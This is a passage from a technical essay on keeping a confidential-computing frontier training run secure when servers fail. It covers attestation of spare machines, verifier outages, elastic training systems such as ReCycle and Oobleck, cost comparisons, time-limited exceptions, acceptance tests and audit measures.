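Widening the reference values probably does the most damage, because a value that is too broad lets in every machine that matches it until somebody notices, while accepting an expired result lets in only one. Engineers also often have reason to change the reference values. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, or 17.3% of all incidents. If every new build needs its own approval, people may be tempted to approve everything that comes from the build server. It's better to make narrow approvals quick by having the build server submit the exact hash of each tested build for two people to approve. The old hash can expire once engineers no longer need to revert to it.

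The policy should also refuse a server with seven GPUs in confidential mode and one outside it, even if staff are tempted to admit it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode. A GPU can also be ready for work without having passed a check. NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide says the attestation software normally switches the GPU to its "ready" state during attestation. If a GPU is in that state but the verifier has no record of it, somebody may have switched it by hand.

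During an outage, an engineer could set up a replacement verifier from a quickstart guide. NVIDIA warns that the verifier in its guide is for evaluation only, and the guide never uses real hardware evidence. The broker should accept decisions only from verifiers that were on its list before the outage.

### Waiting, borrowing or running with fewer machines

Without an approved spare, the operator can wait for one, borrow a machine from a less important attested job, or continue with fewer machines.

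Waiting is the simplest option, but it quickly gets expensive. Lao and colleagues estimate from Amazon's public prices that training on 16,000 GPUs costs $1.44 million a day, or $1,000 a minute.

A borrowed machine has already passed attestation for its own job, but it holds that job's keys and has run that job's code. The operator has to save that job's progress, shut down the virtual machine, boot this run's image and check new evidence. A borrowed machine is therefore no faster than a cold one, which took 401 seconds in the earlier estimate and up to about half an hour if it booted slowly. *ReCycle* (Gandhi, Skiadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) also warns that moving small jobs off shared spares can delay a large job significantly, so the operator should start borrowing when the pool is down to its last spare or two.

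Taking any free machine from the general cluster is risky even without an attacker. ByteDance found that rescheduling after a failure can bring in degraded machines, which then cause new faults.

### How ReCycle and Oobleck shrink a job

The simplest way to run with fewer machines is to drop the failed server's whole copy of the model. In the earlier job with 128 servers, each of the 16 copies is spread over eight servers. One failure would idle seven healthy servers and slow the job by a sixteenth, or 6.3%.

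ReCycle keeps those seven servers working. It gives the failed server's work to its peers, the servers that hold the same stage in the other copies. These already have idle moments in every training step, while they wait for the first data to arrive from earlier stages or for the last corrections to come back from later ones. ReCycle fits the extra work into those moments as follows:

1. It sends the failed server's micro-batches, which are small portions of the training data, to its peers. The peers return the results to the failed server's neighbours.
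2. It splits the calculation of corrections in two. The earlier stages need one part immediately, and the peers postpone the other part until they would otherwise be idle.
3. It lets the stages update their weights at slightly different times, which frees more idle time for the postponed work.

Gandhi and colleagues give an example with three copies of the model, each split into four stages. Losing one of the 12 workers slows training by 33% with the first technique alone, by 7.4% with the first two, and not at all with all three.

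They also give a formula for estimating the extra work. By that formula, the peers can absorb *f* failures in one stage at no cost if

M × f ≤ (D − f) × (P − 1)

where M is the number of micro-batches each copy processes per step, D is the number of copies and P is the number of stages. If M is 32 in the 128-server job, the peers can absorb two failures in the same stage, and a third would slow training slightly.

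In simulations with up to 1,536 GPUs, of which 10% had failed, ReCycle ran 0.5% to 11.5% slower than expected for the number of GPUs remaining. The tests on real hardware used only 32 GPUs. If every server for one pipeline stage fails, the job has to restart from a checkpoint with a new layout.

*Oobleck* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses prepared templates, each describing how to spread the model over a particular number of servers. When a group of four loses a server, the other three switch to the three-server template and copy the missing layers from another group. To survive *f* simultaneous failures, Oobleck keeps at least *f* + 1 complete copies of the model. If too few machines remain for that, it saves its progress and stops. When Gandhi and colleagues replayed a real record of cloud machines leaving and returning, ReCycle trained up to 1.46 times as fast as Oobleck.

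ReCycle also suits an attested run better, because the peers already hold the weights for their stage and need only network keys for their new connections. But the operator should turn off the feature that swaps two workers' positions, which ReCycle may use to move the gap to a later stage, where there is more idle time. A swap would give a healthy server the weights of a second stage, which breaks the rule that each enrolled key gets only one role. Oobleck has this problem more often, because it moves layers between servers whenever a group changes size. With either system, the operator still has to remove the failed machine from the membership list and change the keys it held.

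Shrinking and growing a job both interrupt training. Lao and colleagues measured the pauses for Oobleck and a similar system, Parcae, on 32 GPUs:

| System | Pause when a machine leaves | Pause when a machine joins |
|---|---|---|
| Oobleck | 57 s | Over 100 s |
| Parcae | 21 s | Over 200 s |

Joining took longer than the roughly 100 seconds needed to start an ordinary training job from scratch at the same scale, because the other machines had to wait while the new one set up its software and connections.

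These systems may not work for a frontier run without changes. Neither Oobleck nor Parcae can divide the optimizer state among the copies of the model, as many large runs do. Lao and colleagues couldn't run Oobleck on more than 32 GPUs because preparing the templates took too long. Jang and colleagues, however, expected planning to take only a tiny part of training time even on thousands of GPUs. Engineers tune a large run for one particular layout, and a layout with fewer machines may run out of memory. The operator should therefore test the smaller layout before the run starts and add its code to the approved list.

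### What a wait costs compared with a smaller run

Suppose a run with 2,048 servers has 128 copies of the model, each spread over 16 servers. One server fails and no spare is ready. The operator can wait for a replacement, or drop the affected copy and lose 1/128 of the run's speed. With Oobleck's pauses of 57 and 100 seconds, the smaller run loses the equivalent of

157 + W/128 seconds

of full-speed training, where W is the number of seconds until the replacement is ready. Waiting loses all W seconds. At $1,000 a minute, the costs are:

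| Time until the replacement is ready | Cost of waiting | Cost of dropping one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| 401 seconds (a cold machine) | $6,700 | $2,700 |
| 1 hour | $60,000 | $3,100 |
| 1 day | $1.44 million | $13,900 |

Running with fewer machines loses less training time than waiting if the wait would be longer than about two minutes and 40 seconds. The pauses would probably be longer on 16,384 GPUs than on 32, but even if they were ten times as long, shrinking the job would lose less time for any wait over 27 minutes. A sensible rule is to wait if a replacement is due within a few minutes, and otherwise to shrink the job and start borrowing a machine at the same time. If several machines are missing, the operator can restore them all in a single pause.

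### When the verifier or key broker is down

If members' certificates last eight hours and are renewed every hour, every member can keep training for at least seven hours after an outage begins. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about two servers would need replacing in that time. Dropping two of the 128 copies would slow the run by 1.6%, so an outage of a few hours need not be treated as an emergency.

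Even with several verifiers and brokers, one faulty update could disable them all. The operator should update them one at a time, checking that each still accepts a good machine and refuses a bad one before updating the next.

The operator also has to set an expiry date for each verifier's local copies of reference values and revocation data, because the manufacturers' signatures stay valid too long to be used for this. In a sample result from Intel, the certificates behind NVIDIA's lists of approved measurements are valid until October and December 2027, so a stored list could pass a signature check many months after NVIDIA had withdrawn an entry. An operator might accept reference values for a week and revocation data for a day. After that, the verifier should refuse every machine until it gets new data. Intel notes that error handling with its local NVIDIA verifier is still being improved,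 so the operator should test what happens when the data expires.

The operator can also preapprove spares for admission during a verifier outage. While the verifier is working, it issues a signed ticket to each of two spares and renews the tickets every hour. Each ticket lists the spare's public key, its devices and the policy version, and expires after four hours. During an outage, the broker accepts a ticket once in place of a fresh attestation result, but it still requires a replacement order and releases the keys for only one stage. The spare has to attest again as soon as the verifier is back.

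This relaxes only the rule on fresh evidence. It also gives an attacker who has tampered with a spare a reason to cause an outage, so the reserve should stay small. The 2,048-server run could probably do without the reserve, because it loses so little when a copy is missing. The reserve is more useful in the 128-server job, where each missing copy can mean a 6.3% loss. It doesn't help if every broker is down.

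### Failing closed, and the case for a limited exception

Refusing a doubtful machine may delay the run, but the delay has a known cost, and nobody can undo a leak of the weights. The delay costs much less if the job can shrink. Once the 2,048-server run has dropped a copy, refusing the machine costs about $470 an hour, a small price for keeping an unverified machine away from a frontier model.

An exception is easiest to defend when a problem affects every machine at once. Suppose NVIDIA withdraws a firmware version because of a security flaw, and every member and spare runs it. Applying the policy literally would remove all 2,048 servers, so shrinking the job wouldn't help. Stopping for a three-day update would cost $4.3 million, while adding one more server with the same flaw would barely increase the risk, because the members already hold the weights. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and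 colleagues also lists availability as a security objective, alongside confidentiality and integrity.

This argument is persuasive if the flaw is hard to exploit and staff are already updating the servers in batches. If attackers can use the flaw to steal keys over the network, the operator should stop the run. Even at its strongest, the argument only supports waiving one known condition that the current members also fail. It doesn't support admitting a machine that is in debug mode, has an unlisted GPU, or has produced no evidence.

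An exception should state which machines it covers, which condition it waives and when it ends. One exception can cover all existing members during the update, but each new spare should need its own.

Two people should approve every exception. Under the SL5 draft, at least one approver for operations on the weights must hold the highest of its five clearance levels. The draft also repeats US government advice to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A stalled training run is rarely that urgent, and the job can continue with fewer machines until the second approver is available.

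When the exception automatically expires, the membership service should remove the machine and change the shared keys, unless the machine has passed the full check by then. Stopping the broker from releasing more keys is not enough, because the machine already has some.

The SL5 draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area containing the weights, which would reduce the harm from a bad exception. One sixteenth of Llama 3's weights takes up about 51 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. With a limit of one megabyte per second, sending that much out would take 14 hours, far longer than a four-hour exception lasts. Somebody could still carry a drive out, so the machine's drives have to stay in the building.

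### Acceptance tests and drills

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists nine tests, with the expected result and the records to keep for each. It is part of a 2026 reference architecture that NVIDIA wrote for companies running proprietary models on their own premises, not for training, so it doesn't cover spares or changes of membership. This table adapts four of NVIDIA's tests and adds five:

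| Test | Origin | Expected result | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved spare requests a harmless test key | NVIDIA | The broker releases the key only after attestation succeeds | The verifier's decision and the key release |
| A spare boots the wrong image | NVIDIA | The broker refuses the key | The measurement and the reference value it should have matched |
| One of eight GPUs is outside confidential mode | NVIDIA, adapted | The whole server stays out | The GPU's mode and the reason for refusal |
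| Staff switch off every broker | NVIDIA, adapted | No spare joins, and training continues with fewer machines if a member fails | The type of error, the key and request numbers, and the policy version |
| A spare presents a stale result | New | The broker refuses it and sends a new nonce | Both nonces and the age of the result |
| Staff fit a genuine GPU that isn't on the list | New | The GPU's report is valid, but the policy refuses the server | The expected and actual device identities |
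| A removed machine reconnects | New | The members, broker and checkpoint store all refuse it | The membership list's number, the old certificate and each refusal |
| Three servers fail when two spares are ready | New | Each spare takes one role, and the run shrinks or waits for a third machine | The replacement orders, approvals and times |
| An exception expires | New | The machine leaves the run and the members change their keys | The exception, the new membership list and each member's confirmation |

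The test with one misconfigured GPU can also expose a mistake in the policy. Intel's format for several GPUs stores each GPU's details separately, and a rule written for the older single-GPU format doesn't apply to it. Depending on how the rule is written, it may check nothing.

NVIDIA expects a refusal to come with a specific reason, such as a mismatched measurement or an expired certificate. This makes engineers less likely to bypass the check, since they can't tell a timeout from a hostile machine if they see only "attestation failed".

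The operator should run all nine tests on a small job with dummy weights before training starts, and again after any change to the policy, the verifier or the firmware. It can also practise on the real run by replacing a healthy member. A 20-second pause, TrainMover's upper limit for planned replacements, would cost the 2,048-server run about $330.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should first compare the records of different services. Every key release for a new member should match one verifier decision, one replacement order and one change to the membership list. If a release has no match, either somebody bypassed a check or part of a log is missing. People who can change the policy shouldn't be able to edit these records.

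The auditor should also ask for these measures:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate, by reason | A sudden fall after a policy change, or no refusals at all |
| Age of evidence at admission | Any age over the limit without an approved exception |
| Time from failure to key release | Releases too fast for a real check, or delays long enough to encourage shortcuts |
| Exceptions granted | Repeated waivers of the same condition, or machines still in the run after expiry |
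| Age of the verifier's revocation data | Any admission after the data expired |
| Time spent with fewer machines | A rising total, which suggests the pool is too small |

A refusal rate of zero can mean that the checks aren't working. A run like Llama 3 might admit about 330 replacements. If 1% of honest machines normally failed a check, the chance of 330 passes in a row would be under 4%. The auditor can find out whether the checks work by asking staff to submit a machine that should fail.

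The auditor needs the maximum age of the evidence as well as the average, because admitting one machine on stale evidence is enough to let in a bad one. A very fast key release is also suspicious. The fastest published check of a machine with a GPU took 1.16 seconds, so if the broker released a key a tenth of a second after sending its nonce, it probably used an old result.

The auditor should also see the exception requests that the approvers rejected. If the approvers have never rejected one, the second approval may be only a formality.
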